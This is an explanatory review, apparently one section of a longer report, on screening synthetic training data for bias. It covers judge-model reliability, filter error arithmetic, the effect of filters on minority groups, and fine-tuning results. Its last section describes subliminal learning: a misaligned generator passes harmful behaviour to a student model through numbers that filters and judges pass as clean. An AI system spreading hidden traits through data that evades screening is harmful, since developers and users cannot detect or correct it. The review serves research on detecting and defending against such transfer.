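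| Study | Judge | Judge and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BiasFreeBench*, BBQ answers | GPT-4o mini | 1.0 | – |
| *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.98 | One annotator |
| *BiasFreeBench*, conversations | GPT-4o mini and two moderation tools | 0.7 | – |
| Hida and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| *Guiding LLM Decision-Making* | GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.61 |
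| *CoBia* | Granite Judge | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Most of the figures are versions of kappa. Hida and colleagues used Gwet's AC1 instead, because kappa can be very low when one label is much more common than the other.

The scores of GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, range from near the bottom of the table to the top, so a judge's reliability depends heavily on the task. For the BBQ answers, it only had to match each answer to one of a few options, which is easier than judging whether a single step of reasoning is biased. Uneven labels may have lowered its kappa on the reasoning steps, but people reached 0.61 on the same 100 steps, so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole difference.

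The most favourable result for recent judges is that of Claude Opus 4.8, which agreed with a human annotator on 98.8% of 720 answers. However, the only annotator was an author who knew the study's hypotheses, and judging which group an answer favours is a much narrower task than judging whether a text is biased.

Judges also do well on open hate speech. Becker and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini had a recall of 92% and a precision of 82% on the original HateBench texts. Its F1 of 0.865 matched that of TweetHate, the best specialised detector in the original study. Performance varied by group, from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians. Most errors were false alarms.

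Comments that depend on context are harder for a language model to judge. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert labelled 120 TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants. The expert agreed with the majority of ordinary annotators on 88% of them, but with a language model on only 76%. The model sometimes assumed that a comment referred to immigrants when the text did not make this clear.

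### What improves agreement

Narrow questions help a language model judge text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research in which agreement rose when a checklist of yes-or-no questions replaced a general rating. For a synthetic biography, a developer could ask separately whether the text states a belief about a group, whether it attributes a person's behaviour to their group, and whether it endorses that explanation.

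A written definition also helps human annotators agree. Those given the same instructions as one of *CoBia*'s judges reached moderate agreement with one another. But a shared definition is not always enough for a model to agree with people. In the test of reasoning steps, GPT-4o mini had the same instructions as the human annotators and still agreed with them poorly.

Researchers can improve the definition by testing it. For *How Do People Challenge Racial Stereotypes Online?* (2026), three people labelled small samples over several rounds and used their disagreements to revise the guidelines. The team then tested several models and chose Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose labels matched the human labels most closely.

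Human labels are also useful for setting a threshold. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that people's bias scores followed the same trend as a judge's but covered a narrower range, with higher scores for mild cases and slightly lower scores for severe ones. A score of 4 from the judge may therefore indicate a different level of bias than a 4 from a person.

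Typos and informal writing can also change a model's verdict. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, added typos, slang and missing punctuation to 3,822 responses. Realistic levels of this noise changed 4% to 12% of the verdicts of Llama-3.1-8B, a 2024 model, but only about 2% of those of GPT-5.4. The verdicts mostly changed from neutral to biased. Synthetic text usually has few typos, so the effect matters most when a developer compares synthetic text with human comments. A judge that is sensitive to noise could make the human text look more biased than it is, and the synthetic text look better by comparison.

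Developers can also send texts to people when model judges disagree. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where models mostly agreed, but only 60% of the time where models disagreed. Disagreement between models is therefore a good sign that a text is hard to judge, although experts may not agree on it either.

Having people review only the texts on which judges disagree misses the errors that judges share. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were still wrong about 9% of the time. People therefore also need to review some of the texts on which the judges agree.

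A language model used as a judge may have prejudices of its own. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it covers rated texts differently depending on the dialect, and warns that comparing a small sample of ratings with human labels is unlikely to expose such a bias. A more direct test is to give the judge pairs of texts that have the same meaning but differ in dialect or in a person's name, and check whether its ratings change.

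## How many harmful samples remain after screening, and what does a stricter filter cost?

A dataset builder who knows how often a detector makes mistakes can calculate how many harmful texts remain after screening. Suppose a generator has written 1,000,000 texts, and 2% of them are harmful. The detector has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 3%, and the builder removes every text it flags.

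| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 14,000 | 29,400 | 43,400 |
| Kept | 6,000 | 950,600 | 956,600 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

The 6,000 harmful texts that the filter misses make up about 0.63% of the texts kept. About two-thirds of the texts it removes are harmless. The table counts only texts that are harmful on their own, so it leaves out any skew like the one among the nurses.

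If π is the harmful share before filtering, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false positive rate, then

Harmful share of kept texts = π(1 − *r*) / (π(1 − *r*) + (1 − π)(1 − *f*)).

When harm is rare and the false positive rate is low, this is close to π(1 − *r*), or 0.6% here, so it depends almost entirely on the recall and the initial share of harmful text. If the same rates applied to the 1.35 billion samples in FinePhrase, about 8 million harmful ones would remain.

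Like Perspective's scores, a flag is weaker evidence of harm when harmful texts are rare. Only 32% of the hypothetical detector's flags are correct, compared with 96% on a test set in which half the texts were harmful.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested hate speech detectors on a random sample of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The detectors' average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, was 9.4% on these tweets and 40% on existing academic datasets. The rarity of hate explains part of this gap. The detectors also confused hateful tweets with merely offensive ones, which were 2.5 to 19 times as common, depending on the language or country.

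### What a small hand check can rule out

If the builder reads 100 of the kept texts, chosen at random, the chance that none is harmful is (1 − 0.0063)¹⁰⁰, or about 53%. The builder is therefore more likely than not to find no harmful texts, even though 6,000 remain.

Statisticians use the rule of three to interpret such a result. If a random sample of *n* texts contains no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

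(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

| Texts read | Chance of finding none in the invented case | Highest rate still plausible if none found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 53% | 3% |
| 300 | 15% | 1% |
| 500 | 4% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Finding nothing in 300 texts leaves a rate of up to about 1% possible, which would mean nearly 9,600 harmful texts among those kept.

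The rule assumes that the reader recognises every harmful text. If the reader recognises only half of them, the limit for 300 texts doubles to about 2%. If the reader is a judge model, it may also miss the same texts as the filter.

A builder can find more of the remaining harmful samples by sampling unevenly. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking content. A random sample would contain too few violations, so the company samples more heavily from content that a model scores as risky, while giving every item some chance of selection. It then weights each sampled item by 1 divided by its chance of selection to correct for the uneven sampling.

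In the invented case, suppose that 4,000 of the 6,000 missed texts are in the highest-scoring tenth of the kept texts. A random sample of 300 kept texts would contain about two harmful ones. A sample of 150 from that tenth and 150 from the rest would contain six or seven, and weighting each part by its share of the kept texts would still give an estimate of 0.63% on average. This advantage disappears if the missed texts have low scores, and toxicity classifiers tend to give polite stereotypes low scores.

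### Estimating the harmful share from the flags

The share of texts that a detector flags is not the share that are harmful. The invented detector flags 4.34% of the million texts, more than twice the true 2%. If *q* is the share flagged, then

*q* = *r*π + *f*(1 − π), so π = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*).

The second formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to judge models, using a sample with known labels to estimate the two error rates. In the invented case, it gives the true rate, (0.0434 − 0.03) / (0.70 − 0.03) = 0.02.

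The estimate is very sensitive to the false positive rate. If the builder wrongly believed the rate was 4%, the estimated harmful share would fall from 2% to 0.5%, and if the builder believed it was 2%, the estimated share would rise to 3.4%. Dobi and colleagues likewise find that false positives distort estimates more than missed texts do when violations are rare. If 0.1% of content breaks a rule and the false positive rate is also 0.1%, about half of all flags are wrong.

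A detector with low recall can produce a low flag rate even when many harmful samples remain. In one part of *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge model checking the work of AI agents that handled transactions reported no defects. The paper concludes that, without separate human labels, such a result puts no upper limit on the true defect rate.

### Lowering the threshold

Now suppose the builder lowers the threshold until the recall reaches 90%, and the false positive rate rises to 15%.

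| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts removed | 14,000 | 18,000 |
| Harmful texts kept | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless texts removed | 29,400 | 147,000 |
| All texts kept | 956,600 | 835,000 |
| Harmful share of kept texts | 0.63% | 0.24% |

At the original threshold, the filter removes about two harmless texts for each harmful one. Lowering the threshold removes another 4,000 harmful texts and 117,600 harmless ones, or about 29 harmless texts for each harmful one.

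People could read the texts that score between the two thresholds and remove only the harmful ones. Reading all 121,600 at one minute each would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for one person. Tonneau and colleagues found a similar trade-off on Twitter. People would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of the hate speech. Reviewing 1% would catch only 20% to 40% of it in most of the languages and countries they studied.

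### Whose texts the filter removes

The 15% false positive rate is an average, and detectors flag some kinds of harmless text far more often than others. In Jigsaw's early tests, Perspective API rated "I am a gay man" as toxic because the sentence names an identity. Hartmann and colleagues note that Jigsaw published this failure and ran a public competition on the problem, which is rare for a commercial provider. *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Human-Like Social Stereotypes* (Davani, Atari and colleagues, 2021) attributes this kind of error to the large amount of hate speech on social media that contains the word "gay".

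In the invented case, suppose that 5% of the harmless texts mention a minority group, and that the detector wrongly flags these texts at twice the average rate. At the original threshold, the filter removes 6% of them, and the group's share of the harmless texts falls only from 5% to 4.8%. At the lower threshold, the filter removes 30% of them, and the share falls to 4.1%. The stricter filter reduces the group's share more, even though the detector still flags these texts at twice the average rate.

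Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, are especially difficult for detectors. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues, 2024) turned tweets by non-binary users into 109 templates and inserted different slurs. Six gender-queer annotators judged 15.5% of the resulting texts harmful if the author belonged to the group that the slur refers to, and 82.4% harmful if the author did not.

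The detectors largely failed to make this distinction. When the author belonged to the group, only 18% of the texts that GPT-3.5 flagged were harmful. Telling it about the author and showing it worked examples raised its F1 from about 0.30 to 0.47. But on texts that clearly came from a member of the group, none of the five detectors scored above 0.24, even with this help. The study used tweets that Detoxify, one of the five, had rated as highly toxic, so the results apply to hard cases, not ordinary posts.

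It is debatable whether synthetic text should contain reclaimed slurs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) argue that a language model cannot safely use reclaimed slurs because it has no identity, though they accept exceptions for some applications. A dialogue between two gay friends might be an exception.

### Two experiments from 2021

Two early experiments showed that strong measures against toxicity can affect the language of minority groups. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and measured the model's perplexity, or how badly it predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

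One method steers the model away from text that a classifier labels toxic. It multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English, the researchers' term for English typical of White Americans, and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mention minority identities. As the researchers gradually strengthened another method, perplexity on African-American English rose from about three times that on White-aligned English to almost 400 times at a strong setting. The method's default setting made perplexity nearly infinite, so the 400-fold gap probably comes from a model that was close to breaking down.

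Xu and colleagues changed an existing model, whereas Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind filtered the training data. They scored the documents in C4, a large collection of web text, with Perspective, removed those that scored above a threshold, and trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on the rest. A threshold of 0.2 left 85% of the collection, 0.1 left 57%, and 0.05 left 22%.

The filtered models produced less toxic text but became worse at predicting text in general. At the strictest threshold, the model performed about as well as an unfiltered one less than a third of its size. Predictions worsened most for text about marginalised groups and for tweets in African-American English. Before filtering, the model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but afterwards it did worse on text about female actors. Among ethnic groups, the model had been best at predicting text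 about Hispanic Americans, but filtering reduced its performance on that text the most.

The experiment also showed that false positives make up a larger share of flags as harm becomes rarer. After the strongest measures, human raters judged most of the outputs that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be harmless. Of the strictest model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Similarly, if the invented detector kept its original threshold and screened new text that was only 0.24% harmful, about 95% of its flags would be wrong.

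### What later audits found

Newer filters have not solved the problem. *Data Caricatures* (2025) tested 16 automated filters on web texts and found that 13 were more likely to remove texts in African American Language than texts in White Mainstream English. However, the comparison relies on a classifier that often misidentifies the dialect. In a check on C4, human annotators found features of African American Language in less than a third of the texts that the classifier rated at least 80% likely to contain them. Many of the others were lists of search terms or artists' names.

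Filters also differ in whose mentions they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted how often seven filters removed sentences or documents that mention named people. A filter based on a list of sexual words removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. They conclude that filtering affects women most, but their two quality filters removed far more text and affected men more. One quality filter removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women.

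The most recent audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), tested four filters and three guard models on sentences from web pages. The table shows the percentage of sentences that the guard models and the list of sexual words flagged, grouped by whom the sentences mention.

| Detector | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5 | 38.1 | 19.4 | 30.1 |
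| MD-Judge | 33.0 | 48.1 | 31.3 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6 | 68.3 | 42.1 | 56.5 |
| Word list | 48.5 | 76.8 | 47.3 | 61.4 |

These percentages are high because every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one of the four filters. They also include correct flags as well as false positives, so some of the differences could reflect real differences in content. For instance, Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences that mention Central Americans, but the list of sexual words matched 99.3% of them, so the model may have flagged them for sexual content rather than for mentioning the region.

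Human judgments suggest many of the flags were wrong. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged and 91.3% of those the guard models flagged. The sample deliberately included many sentences that the detectors disagreed on, so the error rate on ordinary text is probably lower.

All of these studies used tweets, web pages or other human writing, and the rates could differ for synthetic text. Unlike a collector of web pages, a builder of synthetic data can also generate replacements for the texts that the filter removes. But if the new texts come from the same prompts and pass through the same filter, they restore only the size of the dataset. In the invented case, the minority group's share would stay at 4.1% unless the builder asked for more texts about the group and manually restored harmless ones that the filter had removed.

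### What the documentation should report

Users of a dataset can do these calculations only if its makers publish the necessary figures. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found that developers rarely release their filtering code, and that recent reports describe the filters only in general terms. The report on Google's Gemma, for example, mentions heuristics and classifiers that remove harmful or low-quality content but gives little further detail. A related problem is that studies of synthetic text use different criteria to evaluate it, as Ramesh and colleagues found.

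The table lists what a user would need to know, with entries for the invented dataset.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | Name, version, date of use and any written policy or prompt |
| Definition of harm | What the detector is meant to find, and what it does not cover |
| Threshold | The score used, and the 43,400 texts removed |
| Error rates | Recall of 70% and false positive rate of 3%, on 10,000 labelled texts |
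| Hand check | 300 random kept texts, none harmful, so a rate of up to about 1% is possible |
| Effect on groups | False positive rate for each group and language |

Some of these items follow researchers' recommendations. Hartmann and colleagues want detector developers to report performance for each language. Stranisci and colleagues ask for documentation of how often a filter's word list flags text about different groups.

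The labelled texts should be a random sample of the unfiltered dataset. Recall measured on a public benchmark may not apply to that dataset, because the benchmark's harmful texts may be easier or harder to detect. For this reason, Dobi and colleagues estimate their labelling model's error rates on items sampled in the same way as those in the main measurement.

The sample also has to be large, because recall is estimated only from the harmful texts in it. A random 1,000 texts from the invented dataset would contain about 20 harmful ones. If the detector caught 14 of them, the estimated recall would be 70%, with a plausible range of about 48% to 85%. The filter could then have missed between 3,000 and 10,400 harmful texts. With 10,000 labelled texts, the plausible range for recall would narrow to between 63% and 76%.

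Even 10,000 texts may be too few to measure every error rate for a small group. If 5% of the texts mentioned the group, the sample would include about 490 harmless texts about it, enough to show that the detector wrongly flags them more often than other harmless texts. It would include only about ten harmful texts about the group, too few for a useful estimate of the detector's recall on them.

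## Does screening a dataset make the trained model less biased?

A filter's error rates describe its effect on the dataset but not on a model trained on it. Removing toxic text seems to make models less toxic. Shimabucoro and colleagues found this when they fine-tuned models on the least toxic answers, as did Welbl and colleagues when they filtered pretraining text. The evidence that filtering reduces stereotypes is weaker. In December 2025, Görge and colleagues reported that three models fine-tuned on carefully cleaned text did not consistently score better on bias tests.

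### Cleaning the text

The team cleaned the same news and web text it had used to test its representation score. People wrote this text, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about synthetic text. The team ran four cleaning steps separately for gender, age and religion.

The screening began with lists of words for each group. GPT-4.1's unedited lists covered about 80% of the female words and 84% of the male words in an established list, while those from Llama 3.3-70B covered just over half. Words for age groups were harder to list than words for gender. Only 19 words for middle-aged people passed a human check, because words such as "parent" can apply at many ages.

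Next, a program counted the listed words. It found 592,243 male words and 235,461 female ones, so 72% of the gendered words were male.

The stereotype filter then removed 13,452 sentences, or 2.6% of those that mentioned a gender. The team checked the filter on 134 human-labelled sentences from the collection. Its first step alone was right 68.7% of the time, and scoring the strength of each stereotype raised this to 79.9%. Llama Guard 3 was right 68.7% of the time and Perspective API 67.2%. The team chose the cut-off that worked best on those same sentences, so the filter would probably be less accurate on new text.

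The last step was counterfactual augmentation. A common form of this adds a copy of a text with the group words swapped. For example, a dataset containing "He is a software developer" would gain "She is a software developer", which balances the genders and weakens the link between men and the job. Görge and colleagues instead replaced the original sentence to avoid enlarging the dataset, and they swapped words only from larger groups to smaller ones.

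They compared two versions of this step. The simple version changes each eligible sentence with a probability of 50%. The careful version skips sentences about politics or history, estimates how many swaps would balance the groups, and uses a language model to choose most of the new words and check the results. In the table, a representation score of 0 means an even split, and "correct" is the share of 100 decisions to swap or keep a sentence that a human checker approved.

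| Attribute | Score before | Simple: score | Simple: correct | Careful: score | Careful: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.216 | 0.121 | 40% | 0.080 | 77% |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.054 | 23% | 0.334 | 78% |
| Religion | 0.409 | 0.217 | 6% | 0.378 | 46% |

For gender, the careful version did better on both measures. For age and religion, it hardly changed the balance because it found few sentences it could safely alter (only 1,216 for religion). The simple version balanced the religions better, but nearly all of its decisions were wrong. Görge and colleagues explain that a sentence that mentions a religion is usually about that religion, whereas pronouns are often incidental. For example, replacing "Muslims" with "Buddhists" in a sentence about Ramadan would make it false.

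### What fine-tuning does on its own

Görge and colleagues fine-tuned three models from 2024 and 2025 (Qwen3-0.6B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B) on text they had cleaned to reduce gender bias. They also fine-tuned each model on a similar amount of uncleaned text, because fine-tuning can change a model's bias scores whatever the text contains. Many earlier studies of this kind compared the fine-tuned model only with the original.

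The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B with the careful version of swapping. RedditBias and CrowS-Pairs test whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotyped sentences than to altered versions. HONEST counts hurtful completions, and the BBQ scores come from that benchmark's ambiguous questions about gender.

| Benchmark | Ideal score | Original model | Uncleaned text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
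| RedditBias | 0 | −4.75 | −1.16 | −1.55 |
| HONEST | 0 | 0.147 | 0.124 | 0.121 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 0.5 | 0.641 | 0.603 | 0.625 |
| BBQ | 0 | 0.112 | 0.016 | 0.077 |

The model trained on cleaned text (last column) showed less bias than the original model on all four benchmarks, but training on the uncleaned text reduced bias more on three of them. The improvement over the original model therefore does not show that cleaning reduced bias.

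The other two models also gave mixed results. Across the three models and four benchmarks, the version trained on carefully cleaned text scored better than the original in nine of the 12 comparisons, but better than the version trained on uncleaned text in only four. Many of the differences are small enough to be chance, so these counts do not show that cleaning made the models worse. But a study that compared the cleaned-text version only with the original could easily credit the cleaning with an effect of fine-tuning.

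Llama 3.1 8B also lost some general ability. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell from 60.0% to 54.6% after training on the cleaned text. The cleaning probably did not cause this loss, because accuracy fell slightly more, to 53.6%, in the control trained on the uncleaned text.

### A clearer effect on occupations

Görge and colleagues also designed a simpler test, in which the models completed openings such as "The nurse is a". Ten openings named a stereotypically female job and ten named a stereotypically male one, and each model completed every opening 100 times. The next table shows what percentage of the gendered words in the completions were female, calculated from the paper's scores.

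| Model | Jobs | Original model | Uncleaned text | Cleaned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | Female-stereotyped | 78 | 85 | 95 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Male-stereotyped | 36 | 29 | 65 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Female-stereotyped | 73 | 72 | 87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Male-stereotyped | 25 | 19 | 51 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Female-stereotyped | 71 | 60 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Male-stereotyped | 21 | 20 | 47 |

Training on the cleaned text raised the female share for both kinds of job. This brought the male-stereotyped jobs close to an even split in the two Llama models but made the female-stereotyped jobs more lopsided. The swapping probably explains this, because it turned sentences about men into sentences about women and never the reverse, so it added sentences about female engineers but none about male nurses.

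The link between gender and occupation did weaken when the models were trained on cleaned instead of uncleaned text. The gap between the two kinds of job fell from 40 percentage points to 27 for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 53 to 36 for Llama 3.2 1B. It also narrowed for Qwen3-0.6B, though partly because a share of 95% cannot rise much further. The test used only twenty openings, but it suggests that the cleaning had an effect that the standard benchmarks largely missed.

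### Possible reasons for the mixed results

One explanation is that the models had already learned the stereotypes in pretraining. The fine-tuning text contained 18.7 million tokens, a tiny fraction of a typical pretraining dataset. Deleting stereotyped sentences from so small a dataset would not remove associations a model had already learned. Removing them would take examples that contradict the stereotype, and the swapping supplied these only for women. Görge and colleagues accept that a model trained from scratch on unbiased text might turn out differently, but pretraining was too expensive for them to test this.

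The problem may also lie in the benchmarks, which measure different things and, according to earlier studies, often give conflicting results. When the team trained Llama 3.1 8B on the gender-neutral version of its collection, the model's RedditBias score improved greatly, from −4.75 to −1.47, but its BBQ score worsened from 0.112 to 0.155. A developer could therefore report success or failure depending on which benchmark they chose.

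Finally, the cleaned text may still have contained bias that the filter could not detect. The filter misses biased sentences that contain no listed word and stereotypes that span two sentences, as in the paper's example "She is a woman. They are known to be bad drivers". It also kept any stereotype it scored as weak. The team measured how evenly male and female words appeared after the swapping, but not how strongly each gender was still linked with particular jobs or traits.

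These explanations are compatible, and the experiment does not show how much each one contributes. The occupation test supports the first two, since it revealed a real change that the benchmarks did not detect and a female stereotype that remained after the cleaning. A researcher could test the third by counting the associations left in the cleaned text and checking whether the trained models reproduce them.

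### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Synthetic text raises a further problem called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up traits from text that does not mention them. Cloud, Le and colleagues demonstrated this with several kinds of text in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, April 2026).

In their main experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format. The researchers kept 10,000 of the remaining answers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on them, without the instruction about owls. They asked this copy for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings. It chose the owl 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

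The trained models shifted towards the generator's preference for all five animals and all five trees in the experiment. Numbers from a generator that was not instructed to have a preference caused no comparable shift, so training on numbers alone was not enough to produce the effect.

Models also passed on more serious traits. Cloud and colleagues took numbers generated by a version of GPT-4.1 whose earlier training had made it give harmful answers, and removed 34 with bad associations, such as 666. A copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to almost 10% of neutral questions, compared with less than 1% for the controls. Training on worked solutions to school maths problems gave a figure of about 8%, even after a filter had removed all wrong answers and every solution that a judge model flagged as suspicious.

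The researchers read samples and used a judge model to look for references to the trait that the filters might have missed, but found nothing reliable. When they put the numbers in a model's prompt instead of training on them, the model's preferences did not change.

Stronger evidence comes from pairs of different models. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not reliably affect Qwen2.5-7B, and most pairs of different GPT models gave the same result. The exception was GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly began as the same base model. If the numbers contained hints about owls, they should have affected all of these models in much the same way.

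### Why the base model matters

Cloud and colleagues prove that imitating a generator tends to pull a model towards it if both started with the same parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A simplified version of the argument is short. Let Δ be the small change in parameters that gave the generator its trait, and let *J* describe how a model's outputs on the training text respond to small changes in its parameters. The generator's outputs then differ from the original model's by about *J*Δ. Suppose a copy of the original model takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference. Its parameters change by about η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ, where η depends on the step size. The overlap between this change and the generator's is

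Δ · (η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ) = η‖*J*Δ‖²,

which can never be negative. Whatever the text is about, the trained model moves towards the generator or, in rare cases, neither towards it nor away from it.

If the two models started with different parameters, the same change would affect each one differently, and the guarantee would no longer hold. The proof also covers only one small step, so it does not show how much of a trait a model will acquire over thousands of steps, or whether anyone would notice.

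Later studies suggest that a shared base model strengthens the effect but is not always necessary. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports statistically significant transfer of preferences between different small models through number sequences, though not for every preference in every pair of models.

### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argued that the effect depends on a particular way of fine-tuning. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheap and popular method that Görge and colleagues also used. It leaves a model's original weights *W*₀ unchanged and trains a small addition to them:

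*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*.

Here *B* and *A* are narrow matrices, α controls the size of the addition, and *r* is its rank, which limits how complex it can be. For a weight matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, a rank of 8 means training 64,000 numbers instead of the 16 million that full fine-tuning changes.

Nief and colleagues repeated the animal experiment at many ranks, mainly with Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was weak at very low ranks, peaked in the middle and faded at high ones. A preference for cats passed on best at rank 8, and a preference for eagles at rank 64. The effect disappeared under full fine-tuning. The researchers could not check whether this applies to the original GPT results, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

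They also found that the effect depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question. One model trained on a wolf-lover's numbers mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. With an empty system prompt, it mentioned them in 12.9%, not far above the untrained model's 8.9%. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is a fragile and unstable way for traits to pass between models.

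In a November reply, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out that the June study used the same learning rate (the setting for how far each training step moves the parameters) at every rank. In this set-up, lower ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate separately for each rank, the peak at middle ranks disappeared and the lowest ranks showed the strongest effect. With 25,800 examples from a generator told to love cats, a model trained at rank 1 named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned model.

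The amount of text also mattered. With 500,000 examples, the preference passed on strongly at every LoRA rank tested and under full fine-tuning. Repeating 10,000 examples up to 40 times had a much weaker effect at the higher ranks than using 25,800 different ones. Feng and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning does not require LoRA. They generally report the learning rate that produced the strongest effect in a model that still wrote coherent text, so their figures don't show how strong the effect usually is.

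This reply answers the claim about LoRA better than the one about system prompts. Feng and colleagues tested their models with the same default system prompt they had used in training, so they did not repeat the comparison in which the effect had faded. Other researchers have also found signs of the effect outside low-rank training. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a study of models that handle images, the effect persisted at rank 256 and partly survived full fine-tuning. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) found the same peak as the June study but notes the correction, and treats the combined influence of rank, learning rate and data as an open question.

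Full fine-tuning needs more text, but that offers dataset builders little reassurance, because 500,000 examples is small for a synthetic dataset. FinePhrase has more than 2,000 times as many. However, all the examples in these experiments came from a generator with one strong, deliberately added preference, unlike the examples in most real datasets.

### From favourite animals to stereotypes

Most of the traits in this research are simple preferences, such as a favourite animal or tree, so applying the results to social stereotypes is mainly inference. A stereotype can affect many different kinds of text, and a model might not pass it on as easily as a single favourite word.

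Some newer experiments come closer to social bias. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, found that models passed on preferences for politicians more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a generator with a preference for Donald Trump, Qwen2.5-7B named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. But Ministral 8B showed almost no effect, and Qwen became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from generators that favoured them.

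*Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov, 2026) reports that preferences for facial features, including beards and headwear, can also pass between models that handle images. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tests a behaviour tied to gender. The generator answered in French when a prompt contained a female name, and the trained model did the same for 23.5% of such prompts but never for prompts with male names. This resembles a stereotype because the model treats people differently by gender, but the choice of French is arbitrary. The most direct evidence is from *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, which reports that three model families had higher bias scores on BBQ after training on harmless-looking text from a deliberately biased generator.

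None of this shows that an ordinary generator passes on its ordinary stereotypes through maths problems or tables. The role of the base model suggests that subliminal learning would add little to a stereotype the generator acquired in pretraining, because any model with the same base already has it. Subliminal learning is more likely to pass on a bias that the generator acquired later, through tuning or from its prompt. For instance, tuning made OLMo 3 more likely to write about women, and the base version might shift the same way if trained on the tuned version's maths solutions. These studies did not test such a case.

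Hatami and colleagues recommend testing models after training, because checking the data may not be enough. Based on the experiments, a developer could train one copy of a model on the screened text and another on text from a generator without the suspected bias, using the same prompts, filter and training settings. If the two copies write differently about women and men, the difference probably came from the generator, even if no detector can find bias in the training text.
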